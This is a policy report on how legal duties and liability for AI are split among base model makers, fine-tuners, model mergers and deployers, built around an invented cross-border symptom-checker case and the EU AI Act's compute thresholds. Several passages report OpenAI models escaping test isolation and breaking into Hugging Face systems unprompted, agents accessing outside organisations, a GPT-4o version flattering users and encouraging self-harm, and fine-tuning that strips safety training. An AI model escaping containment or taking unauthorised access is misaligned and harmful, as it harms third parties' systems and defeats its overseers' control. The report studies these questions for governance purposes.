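# Splitting responsibility for AI across base model makers, fine-tuners and deployers in different countries

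## How one AI system passes through several companies and countries

Many AI products combine the work of several companies, some of which have never dealt with one another. One company trains a large general-purpose model. Others adapt it or combine it with other models, and another builds a product on the result and offers it to the public. These companies are often in different countries. When the product injures someone, lawmakers and courts must decide which company had a legal duty to prevent the harm and which must pay for it. The European Union, the United States and China have answered this differently, and one product can be subject to the laws of more than one of them.

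### From base model to product

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for governments by more than 100 experts, divides the making of an AI system into stages and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages.

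Pretraining is by far the most expensive stage. The base model maker runs large amounts of text, images or audio through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. A run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model with broad abilities and no particular purpose. Its maker chose the data and monitored the whole run, but cannot know everything others will use the model for.

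A fine-tuner trains those finished weights further on a smaller, specialised set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. This usually changes the weights only slightly, but it can change the model's behaviour a lot. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which even well-meant fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe. The fine-tuner has its own data and test results, but often knows little about what went into the base model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can fine-tune a model without knowing how the original maker built it, and that the original maker need not know how or why anyone fine-tunes it.

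Model merging combines the weights of two or more finished models into one. The simplest method is a weighted average:

merged weights = a × (weights of model 1) + (1 − a) × (weights of model 2)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that the person doing the merge picks. With a = 0.5, a weight of 0.20 in the first model and 0.40 in the second becomes 0.30, and the software does the same calculation for every other weight. The method uses no training data and corrects no errors, so it needs almost no training compute. For a model with 400 billion weights, two multiplications and one addition per weight come to about 1.2 × 10^12 operations. A fine-tuning run of 10^23 operations uses about 80 billion times as many. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes free merging software that runs on a laptop without a graphics processor.

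Averaging works only on closely similar models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the models must have the same architecture, so that their weights correspond one to one, and should descend from the same base model. Networks trained separately may store the same skill in different places, in which case averaging them mixes unrelated parts. Fine-tunes of the same base model stay close to their shared starting point, and so to each other. Under a standard smoothness assumption, the error added by averaging grows at most with the square of the distance between the two sets of weights.

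Even so, the person who merges two models cannot predict the result's behaviour from the originals, so anyone who wants to know what the merged model does has to test it. Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with a chat model from Meta; both are derived from Meta's Llama 2. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the medical model scored 38.4% and the chat model 35.9%, while a model made by simply averaging the two scored 39.1%. A more elaborate merging method produced a model that scored 36.4%, worse than the medical model alone.

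At the end of the chain, a company turns a model into a system that people can use. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other applications. The company that builds such a system may not change any weights. It writes the instructions that steer the model, decides which filters and databases to attach, and chooses which users to serve. In everyday usage, this company is the deployer. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses "deployer" more narrowly, for those who use a system under their own authority, and calls a company that develops a system and markets it under its own name a "provider". Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that this causes confusion, and add that nobody along the chain fully understands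 how the whole system works.

### Access through an API or by download

A maker can give other companies access to its model in two main ways. It can offer an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send requests and receive answers while the weights stay on computers controlled by the maker or its cloud partner. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone can download and run them.

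A maker that offers its model through an API keeps control of it. The maker can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its terms, and repair or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had a similar fault, OpenAI could stop offering it and release a better model, but it could not repair or withdraw the copies already on other people's machines. A maker also cannot rely on filters that it ships with published weights, because whoever runs the model can switch them off.

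Control through an API also has limits, because some makers let customers fine-tune a closed model through it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* (2026) cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections this way. It also cites Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of an open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. The maker of the closed model can at least shut the customer out afterwards. Some arrangements fall between API access and public weights, such as access for approved researchers only. Once the weights are public, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), checks on customers and monitoring of use fall to the platforms that distribute the model and the companies that deploy it.

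A company that rents a model through an API has an account with the maker and usually a contract, and whoever runs the servers can record its requests. A company that downloads a model's weights may be unknown to the maker. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are more often modified and redistributed many times, frequently across borders.

### Who depends on whom

The most extensive attempt to chart these dependencies is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers started with 36 large model makers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, and searched Google for each one's partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships between pairs of organisations, such as supply, investment, ownership and regulation, from more than 13,000 documents.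 After they combined duplicate names and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links remained.

The links are very unevenly spread, with the best-connected tenth of companies holding about 80% of them. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all companies have equally many links and 1 when a single company has them all, is 0.835. In the part of the network that concerns models, the top tenth hold nearly 85%. Cen and colleagues calculate that this model network of 1,204 companies is as concentrated as one of about 28 equally connected companies. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links overall. If one counts only the supply of goods and services, 852 organisations are two steps downstream of OpenAI, so a fault near the top of the network could affect many organisations.

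Some of these links cross geopolitical divides. In the data, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. DeepSeek, a Chinese maker of open-weight models, is among the fifteen organisations with the most supply links. A clustering algorithm sorted the network into groups that partly follow geopolitical lines, but about 55% of all links connect organisations in different groups.

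The extraction behind these numbers looks sound. The researchers checked 50 random entries by hand and found 45 right in every field and one with the wrong status. The other four had sources that could no longer be checked. The choice of documents is a bigger problem. The search started from 36 names, which makes those names look central whether or not they are. The searches were also in English and found only what companies or journalists had made public. The figures count relationships rather than money or use, and Cen and colleagues think weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. The broad finding that many companies depend on few suppliers seems safe to me, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

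The map also misses the smallest participants in the chain, such as a person who posts a modified model without a press release. Most of that activity takes place on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, which held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 according to *modelDNA* (2026). In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and found family trees of fine-tunes that ranged from small to very large. Models at least two rounds of modification away from their origin account for 7% of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

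### Duties, liability and who pays in the end

A regulatory duty is an obligation to a public authority, such as a duty to test a model or keep records about it. The authority can enforce it with orders or fines even if nobody has been harmed. Liability is an obligation to compensate someone who has been harmed. A company may be liable even if it has met every regulatory duty.

Under fault liability, the injured person must show that the company took less care than the law required. Strict liability removes that requirement, but the injured person must still prove the harm and its cause and, in product liability, that the product was defective.

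If several companies are jointly and severally liable for an injury, the injured person can collect the full amount from any one of them. The company that paid can then recover a share from the others, which is called recourse. For example, if three companies are equally responsible for a loss of €90,000, the injured person can collect all of it from one company, which can then claim €30,000 from each of the other two. If one of those two is bankrupt or out of reach, the remaining companies bear its share, not the injured person.

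### A symptom checker with four makers

With an invented case, readers can compare the different rules on the same facts. Its figures are in floating-point operations (FLOP), which engineers use to measure training computation and some AI laws use to set thresholds.

| Party | Country | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | China | Trains a base model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights |
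| Company B | United States | Fine-tunes A's model for medical advice with 10^23 FLOP and publishes the result |
| Developer C | Brazil | Merges B's model with another fine-tune of A's model and posts the merged weights |
| Company D | Germany | Builds a symptom checker on C's model and offers it to the public |

A patient in France uses the symptom checker, follows its advice and suffers harm.

B's training run used one three-hundredth as much computation as A's. C's merge used almost none, and D trained nothing. B, C and D each downloaded their model, as American companies already do with Chinese weights, and none of them had to ask the previous party for access. The bad advice may have come from A's training data, B's medical examples, the way the two models combined in C's merge, or the instructions and filters that D put around the model, but the patient knows only the name on the app.

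## The case for holding the base model maker responsible

On this view, the company that did the large training run should be held responsible first when a general-purpose model causes harm, even if many other companies have worked on the model since. In the symptom-checker case, that is Company A. The EU already imposes regulatory duties on model makers. Liability is less settled, and in the United States the main proposals are still bills.

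### Knowledge, repair and money

The base model maker picked the training data, ran the tests and kept the records, but an injured person sees only what the model put out. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, drafts template bills for legislators. In its summary of one bill, it calls proving negligence or a defect an impossible burden when the relevant choices are locked inside a few laboratories. In its summary of another, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says that the companies best placed to prevent harm face the least accountability.

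An incident in July 2026 only partly supports this, because it shows that a maker can have the best evidence and still not be looking at it. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. According to press reports recounted in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

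The maker can also correct a fault at its source. If the bad medical advice comes from errors in A's training data, B, C and everyone else who built on A's weights have inherited those errors. A could repair the base model once, while B, which never saw the data, would have to guess at the cause. The repair would reach every customer at once through an API, but with published weights B would have to repeat its fine-tuning, C redo the merge and D switch to the result before the repair took effect.

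Makers of leading models usually have more money than the companies downstream, some of which fail. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, noted in October that the chatbot company Character.ai was filing for bankruptcy. A large maker can also spread the cost of claims across its customers. With 10 million paying customers, it could cover €50 million of claims a year by charging each €5 more a year. A start-up facing the same claims alone would probably close.

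That reasoning holds for ordinary losses, but a company worth €100 billion that causes €1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, and liability gives it no financial reason to prevent the rest. A maker that gives its weights away, as A does, may also have few customers to charge.

### Strict liability for dangerous models

American courts require proof of fault in most injury cases, but apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite, which can injure bystanders even when everyone is careful. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, argues that advanced models belong in this class. They are getting better at breaking into computer systems, and their safeguards are bound to be imperfect, so some risk remains even with reasonable care. Under strict liability, judges and juries would no longer have to work out from the latest research what a careful developer would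 have done.

Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, while hacking mostly causes financial loss and data theft. The proposal also would not necessarily make the base model maker liable. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable, and anyone could host a model whose weights are published.

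The strict liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) targets developers directly. It gives three reasons for treating frontier AI (the most advanced models) like other abnormally dangerous activities: the risk of grave harm is high, reasonable care cannot remove it, and a few companies carry on the activity for profit. The bill also attributes every catastrophic harm from a model to the people who designed, trained and released it. That goes too far for a chain like the symptom checker's, where B, C and D also made decisions that could have caused the harm.

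The other bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) takes more account of the chain. It declares a frontier model to be a product, which would settle a question American courts are unsure about. It defines a "value chain" that runs from design and training through fine-tuning to deployment, and leaves out anyone whose contribution was too remote from the harm to count as a legal cause. Its definition of "substantial alteration" excludes some changes that a model's release would enable, so a maker could not always escape liability by pointing to a later fine-tuner. The French patient would still have to prove a defect, but the case would fit this bill better than the strict liability one, whose supporters mainly have catastrophes in mind.

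Support for holding makers liable extends well beyond campaigners. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent thinks existing law can hold them liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston who favours strict liability for dangerous AI, is less confident. Weil warned that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, could do things that would be crimes for a human, and that perhaps nobody would be liable under current law. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has itself described liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026,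 *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

Two proposals in Congress would hold developers liable under different standards. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. It also covers the operators of AI agents and provides for both civil and criminal liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft as making it easier for third parties to sue developers. If a developer tested an agent thoroughly and isolated it as well as anyone knows how, but it still broke into a hospital's computers, those precautions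 would be a good defence under the senators' bill but not under Trahan's.

An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would also place liability on the developer first. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg adds that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent. Under such a rule, D's chance of being dismissed from the symptom checker case would depend on whether the patient could collect from A.

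### What Sam Altman proposed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc (2026) relays this from Politico in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* and adds that Altman raised it after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Members of the European Parliament were debating similar ideas in October. Stanciuc does not say whether a victim would have to prove carelessness, which is where the two proposals in Congress differ.

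Altman's framework applies to models based on what they can do. It would cover most makers of leading models, but it could also cover a fine-tuner that turned a harmless model into one capable of cyberattacks. It would probably exclude the symptom checker, where the risk is bad medical advice rather than a cyberattack.

OpenAI's own policy programme is more cautious. *The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026), a 9 September statement by the company's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety rules for a handful of well-funded laboratories. Lehane also wants developers to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development or testing. The statement does not propose who should compensate that organisation.

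### The duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act

The AI Act calls the maker of a general-purpose model its provider. Article 53 sets duties for all these providers, and Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission has published a plain-language guide to the main requirements.

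| Duty | What the maker must do | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities | Record the architecture, training process, data, computing and energy use, and supply the record on request | All general-purpose models, with an open-source exemption |
| Documentation for downstream companies | Explain the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data | All general-purpose models, with an open-source exemption |
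| Copyright policy | Identify and respect rights that copyright holders have reserved | All general-purpose models |
| Training-data summary | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content | All general-purpose models |
| Evaluation | Test the model by standard methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | Models with systemic risk |
| Risk mitigation | Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level | Models with systemic risk |
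| Incident reporting | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay | Models with systemic risk |
| Security | Protect the model and the computers that hold it | Models with systemic risk |

The maker must offer the documentation to downstream companies without waiting for a request, so that a company such as D can understand the model's limits and meet its own legal duties. Like the liability argument, this requirement is based on the premise that the maker knows most, but D remains responsible for what it does with the information.

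Company A trained its model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold above which the law presumes systemic risk. If it makes the weights available on the EU market, it therefore has all eight duties, the open-source exemption does not apply, and it must also appoint a representative in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), makers should estimate their computing use before the large training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the maker must notify the Commission within two weeks, even though the model does not yet exist.

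A can argue that its model is less capable than the computing figure suggests, but it must supply the evidence. It cannot avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as ways of managing the risk. A's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

These rules do nothing directly for the patient. The guidelines apply to the AI Act, not to EU liability law, and a fine on A would not pay anyone's medical bills. The guidelines are also only the Commission's interpretation, which the Court of Justice of the European Union could reject.

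### One model from the first training run to the last use

Makers keep changing their models, for instance by training them further or merging them with others. If the law treated each changed version as a new model, a maker would have to redo its paperwork after each change, and might claim that its duties for the old version had ended. The Commission avoids this by treating everything the maker does after the start of the large training run as development of the same model. This applies both before and after release, even if the maker hires another company to do the work.

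The maker's duties therefore last as long as the model does. The maker must keep the documentation up to date, keep applying its copyright policy, and continuously assess and reduce systemic risk. If A itself trained its model further on medical conversations a year after release, the Commission would treat the result as the same model, and A would have to update its documents and consider whether the risks had changed.

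B's medical fine-tune and C's merge do not become part of A's model. The Commission would treat B or C as the provider of a general-purpose model only if it had used more than a third of the original training compute, and both used far less. So A has duties throughout the life of a model that the patient never used in its original form, while the law's duties for makers of general-purpose models do not clearly cover the changes B and C made.

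The Commission counts a model's use as part of its lifecycle, which suits a model offered through an API better than one like A's, because A cannot control copies of its published weights. A can still keep testing those weights, warn the public about faults and release better versions.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until a year later. Makers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office.

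About three weeks after the new powers took effect, the Commission sent several companies requests for information about their safety practices and compliance with the Act. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute described the requests in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Recalling a report by the news service MLex, he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the recipients. By mid-October the Commission was also looking into incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents had reportedly gained access to outside organisations during testing. On 26 October Stanciuc described this as an investigation of both companies.

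Politicians in Brussels disagree on whether this is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act covers the risks from autonomous agents. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised the level of enforcement and thinks companies are doing too little to avoid losing control of their models.

The incidents also show that it is unclear when a maker's duties begin. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission treats a model's life as starting with the large training run, and may expect notification before that run ends. A maker could therefore dispute its duties over an agent that escapes during an internal test. Scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models developed for internal use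 in Europe.

### Unforeseen uses

Critics object that a maker cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. A could expect people to ask its model about their health, but it could not expect C to combine B's version with another one, or D to attach a faulty medical database.

Advocates of strict liability reply that a maker need not foresee the particular accident. A blasting company pays even if it could not predict where a given rock would land, because it knew that blasting throws rocks. Makers likewise know that a model with strong hacking skills can attack someone, and they can test for those skills before release. This reply works for dangers that a model carries into almost any product, but much less well for the symptom checker, where the risk may come mainly from a database or an instruction that A never saw. Under a rule that excludes causes that are too remote, like the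 one in the institute's product liability bill, a court would have to decide whether A's model was too remote a cause of the harm.

OpenAI trained the models involved in the July break-ins, reduced their safeguards and ran the tests. Holding it responsible for the consequences does not require deciding how far a maker is responsible for the acts of a fine-tuner or deployer in another country, so the break-ins are of little help with that question.

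### Withheld models

If makers had to pay for all the harm their models do, they might release fewer of them. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. This is because a model can be worth more to its users than its maker earns from it. Suppose a release would bring users €100 million of benefit and cause €20 million of expected harm, while the maker would earn €10 million. Society would gain €80 million, but a maker liable for all the harm would lose €10 million and so would not release the model. If the maker publishes the weights and earns nothing from them, even a small expected liability is enough to prevent the release.

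The same calculation shows when restriction is desirable. If the expected harm were €150 million, the release would do more harm than good, and a maker that withheld the model would be doing what the law intended. A maker that sells access can also raise its prices to collect more of the benefit, which a maker that gives its weights away cannot do.

Makers already restrict access for reasons other than strict liability, so its absence does not guarantee open access. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September 2026, it said that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities (Fortune, 2026). This one decision cannot show how much more companies would withhold under a liability rule.

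Lawmakers could limit the rule to the most capable models. Lehane argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed, so such a limit would spare them for now. But Lehane expects open models to approach today's frontier, and Altman has warned of a wave of cybersecurity problems from powerful open models. A rule based on dangerous capabilities would eventually apply to some open models, and it would be hardest on makers that give their weights away.

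Kahn also raises the possibility that liability would push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A maker that must pay for a deployer's mistakes has a reason to build the symptom checker itself, so that it can choose the instructions and filters. That might make the product safer, but it would also strengthen companies that already dominate the supply network.

### Responsibility without control

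A had no say in C's merge or D's symptom checker. Holding A responsible for C's and D's choices seems unfair and may give C and D less reason to be careful. OpenAI's paper on cyber defence reflects a different principle, that developers, companies that host models, deployers and users should each secure the systems they control.

The Future of Life Institute answers that responsibility already doesn't match control, and that the mismatch favours the makers. Both of its summaries accuse developers of using contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or repair the underlying model. This reply is strong for closed models, because a customer who rents access cannot inspect the weights and may not be able to negotiate the contract. It is weaker for published weights, because B and D can test them, retrain them and add filters, and there may be no negotiated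 contract.

A's lack of control was also partly its own choice. It could have offered an API and charged customers enough to cover claims, but it published the weights instead. It is therefore fair to hold A responsible for faults the weights had at release. This argument does not apply to faults that B's medical data or C's merge introduced.

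## The case for holding whoever changes the model responsible

A company that alters a model should, on this view, answer for the harm its changes cause. If company A's model gave safe advice about a drug and company B's altered version does not, B should bear the consequences, even though A did more than 99% of the training.

### Responsibility for the difference

B chose the medical examples, trained the model on them and decided to publish the result. It could have asked the model the same questions before and after training and compared the answers. A had no chance to do this, because B did not have to tell A what it was doing. If B is responsible, it has a reason to run that comparison, and A can publish weights without insuring against harm caused by strangers' changes.

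The principle is harder to apply when a fault has two causes. A's training may have left a weakness that stayed hidden until B's examples brought it out, and B, which never saw A's data, may have had no reason to expect it. B may also be one person with no money. Few people would build on the work of others if every fine-tuner had to answer for the whole model, but exempting all fine-tuners would leave nobody with a duty to check the changes. Legislators therefore need a way to decide which changes matter, and both the EU and California use computation as the measure.

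### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't draw this line. One of its recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, says that fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but doesn't specify when. Article 25 covers substantial modification only for high-risk systems. In *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) call this a significant gap, because organisations almost always adapt existing models instead of building their own.

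The European Commission tried to fill this gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They borrow from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, under which important changes to a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product.

Under the Commission's test, a maker's later work on its own model does not create a new model, so only a change by somebody else can create a new provider. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, who counts as the provider may depend on who controls the weights, so the maker could remain the only provider even though the customer chose the data.

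The change must also be significant, meaning that it significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since this is hard to judge directly, the Commission uses an indicative criterion. It expects a change to be significant if the modifier used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model:

threshold = training compute of the original model ÷ 3

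A used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold for changes to its model is a third of that, 10^25. B used 10^23, which is 1% of the threshold, so B does not become the provider of a model. C's merge took about 10^12 operations, counting only C's own arithmetic.

The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the test would treat large and small models alike. For many language models, it approximates training compute as

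compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

where tokens are words or pieces of words. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of weights unchanged, so when one divides the modifier's compute by the original maker's, everything cancels except the amount of text. A fine-tuner therefore crosses the line roughly when it trains on more than a third as much text as the original maker did. If A's model has 400 billion weights, A trained it on about 12.5 trillion tokens and B on about 42 billion. B would have needed more than 4 trillion to become a provider.

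If a modifier does not know how much compute the original maker used and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP when it does not. The table applies these rules to a fine-tuning run of 10^23 FLOP, the size of B's, on different base models.

| Base model | Does the fine-tuner know its compute? | Threshold (FLOP) | Does a run of 10^23 cross it? |
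|---|---|---|---|
| A's model, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 10^25 | No |
| A's model | No | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Smaller model without systemic risk, 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | 6.7 × 10^23 | No |
| The same smaller model | No | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |

With the smaller model, a fine-tuner doing the same work may or may not count as a provider, depending on whether it knows how much compute the original maker used. Only the maker can be sure of that figure, so by keeping it secret, the maker can create duties for the people who build on its model. They can avoid this if they can make a reasonable estimate, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

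### The duties of a modifier

A fine-tuner that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has duties only for its own change. It must document the change, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of those data. If it is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. A fine-tuner that releases its model under a genuinely open licence can be exempt from documenting the change and appointing a representative, but it must still apply the copyright policy and publish the summary.

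The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full requirements for such models. If B had used more than 10^25 FLOP, it would have had to test the whole modified model and reduce its systemic risks, including those that came from A's training. A provider that fails in its duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

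The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original maker cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. That argument is convincing, but A could not have foreseen B's medical fine-tune either, and B's training run was far too small to count as a large modification.

An earlier version of the rules would probably have covered B. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the draft of April 2025 had fixed thresholds instead of relative ones. A modifier would have become the provider of a general-purpose model at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and taken on the duties for systemic risk at about 3 × 10^24 if the original model was presumed to have it. B's run fell between the two, so B would have had to document its medical data but not manage systemic risk. For changes to A's model, the final rule raised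 the lower threshold by a factor of about 3,000. The draft was stricter with small companies, but it set a low threshold for the lighter duties and a high one for the heavier duties, which seems better than a single threshold for both.

### Merged models with different owners

When anyone creates a model by combining weights, the European Commission counts the compute that trained those weights towards the new model's cumulative total. The law presumes systemic risk if that total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The total for C's merged model is more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP because it includes the compute that trained the original weights.

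It is much less clear whether C is the provider of that model. C merged B's model with another company's fine-tune of A's model. If that company also used 10^23 FLOP, there are three ways to count the compute behind C's change.

| What counts as C's change | Compute (FLOP) | Share of A's original compute | Is C a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C's own arithmetic | About 10^12 | Almost nothing | No |
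| The other company's fine-tuning as well | 10^23 | 0.3% | No |
| Everything that trained the other company's model | 3.01 × 10^25 | 100% | Yes, with duties for systemic risk |

The narrowest count fits the criterion best, because the criterion refers to the compute "used for the modification". The broadest count also has some support in the text, because the European Commission refers to the same annex for the meaning of "training compute" in the one-third test as it does for adding up the compute behind merged weights. But under that count, anyone who merged two large models on a laptop would have to notify the Commission and manage systemic risk. This can hardly be the intention, since the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. C is therefore probably not a provider, unless the Commission finds that the merge significantly changed the model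 in some other way, which it might because the behaviour of a merged model is hard to predict.

The Commission has also not settled how to count training compute when merged models share a base model. Suppose someone merges two light fine-tunes of a base model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The merged model is below the threshold for systemic risk if the base training counts once, but above it, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, if the base training counts once for each fine-tune. Counting it once makes more sense, because the training happened only once.

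When a developer instead uses distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, the annex does not count the larger model's training compute towards the smaller one's total. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, warn that the smaller model may inherit the larger one's risks and still fall below the threshold. They add that the one-third test works only if someone can identify a modification and verify its size. This is difficult for merges like C's, which may come without any record of how much training went into each part.

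### Small changes that add up

B might also have trained A's model in four rounds over a year, each of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each round would be 10% of A's original compute, but the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission has not specified whether such rounds count together. It advises modifiers to keep a running total, because the Act applies across a model's whole lifecycle and adds up computation for other purposes. That seems right for a single company, which could otherwise avoid the rule by stopping and restarting its training.

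When the rounds belong to different companies, adding them up doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three companies work on A's model in turn, and each adds 30% of all the compute behind the version it received. Total compute grows by a factor of 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2. Together the three have done more than half of all the training, but none has crossed the one-third threshold. Training on this scale is rare, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. A long series of small fine-tunes by people who have never met is much more common, and the rule has even less effect on it.

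A series of changes can also take a model past the threshold for systemic risk. If a base model needed 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a fine-tuner adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk. The fine-tuner used only 31% of the original compute, so the one-third criterion does not make it a provider, and the original maker's own model is still below the threshold. Probably nobody has to notify the Commission. Under a rule in the April draft, the fine-tuner would have become the provider because the combined compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The final guidelines for modifiers contain no such rule.

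This leaves it unclear who must ensure that small changes comply with the Act. Orrick infers that the original maker must, since nobody else has the duty. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that a model's lifecycle includes only work by the maker or on its behalf. The duty would also be unworkable for A, because the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original maker what they changed. A maker that sells access can require this information by contract, but A may not know that B exists.

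B might become the provider by putting its own name on the model. Orrick suggests that a company that markets a modified model under its own name or trademark could become the provider even if its change was small. Hacker and colleagues would also accept a name as grounds for provider status, because a company that puts its name on a model uses its reputation to win customers' trust. That argument makes B a provider even though it isn't one under the Commission's criterion.

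### Compute as a measure of changed risk

The amount of computation used to train a model doesn't show what the training changed. Even a small fine-tune can weaken a model's safeguards.

Meyers and colleagues criticise compute thresholds more generally, in a paper for a Brussels think tank that had support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. They argue that developers increasingly improve models through better data, distillation and specialised training instead of sheer scale, so compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. A threshold will then catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They add that companies and regulators will put their effort into calculating FLOP, and perhaps gaming the calculation, when they should be examining the model. They see more merit in counting users, since more people are exposed to a widely used model. But users can be counted only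 after release, and their number doesn't show whether B or A caused a problem.

The case for compute is mainly practical, since a company can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can verify it. The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one at present, partly because many companies must work out for themselves whether the rules apply to them. The Commission also wants to protect small firms, and it explains in its answers to common questions that the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

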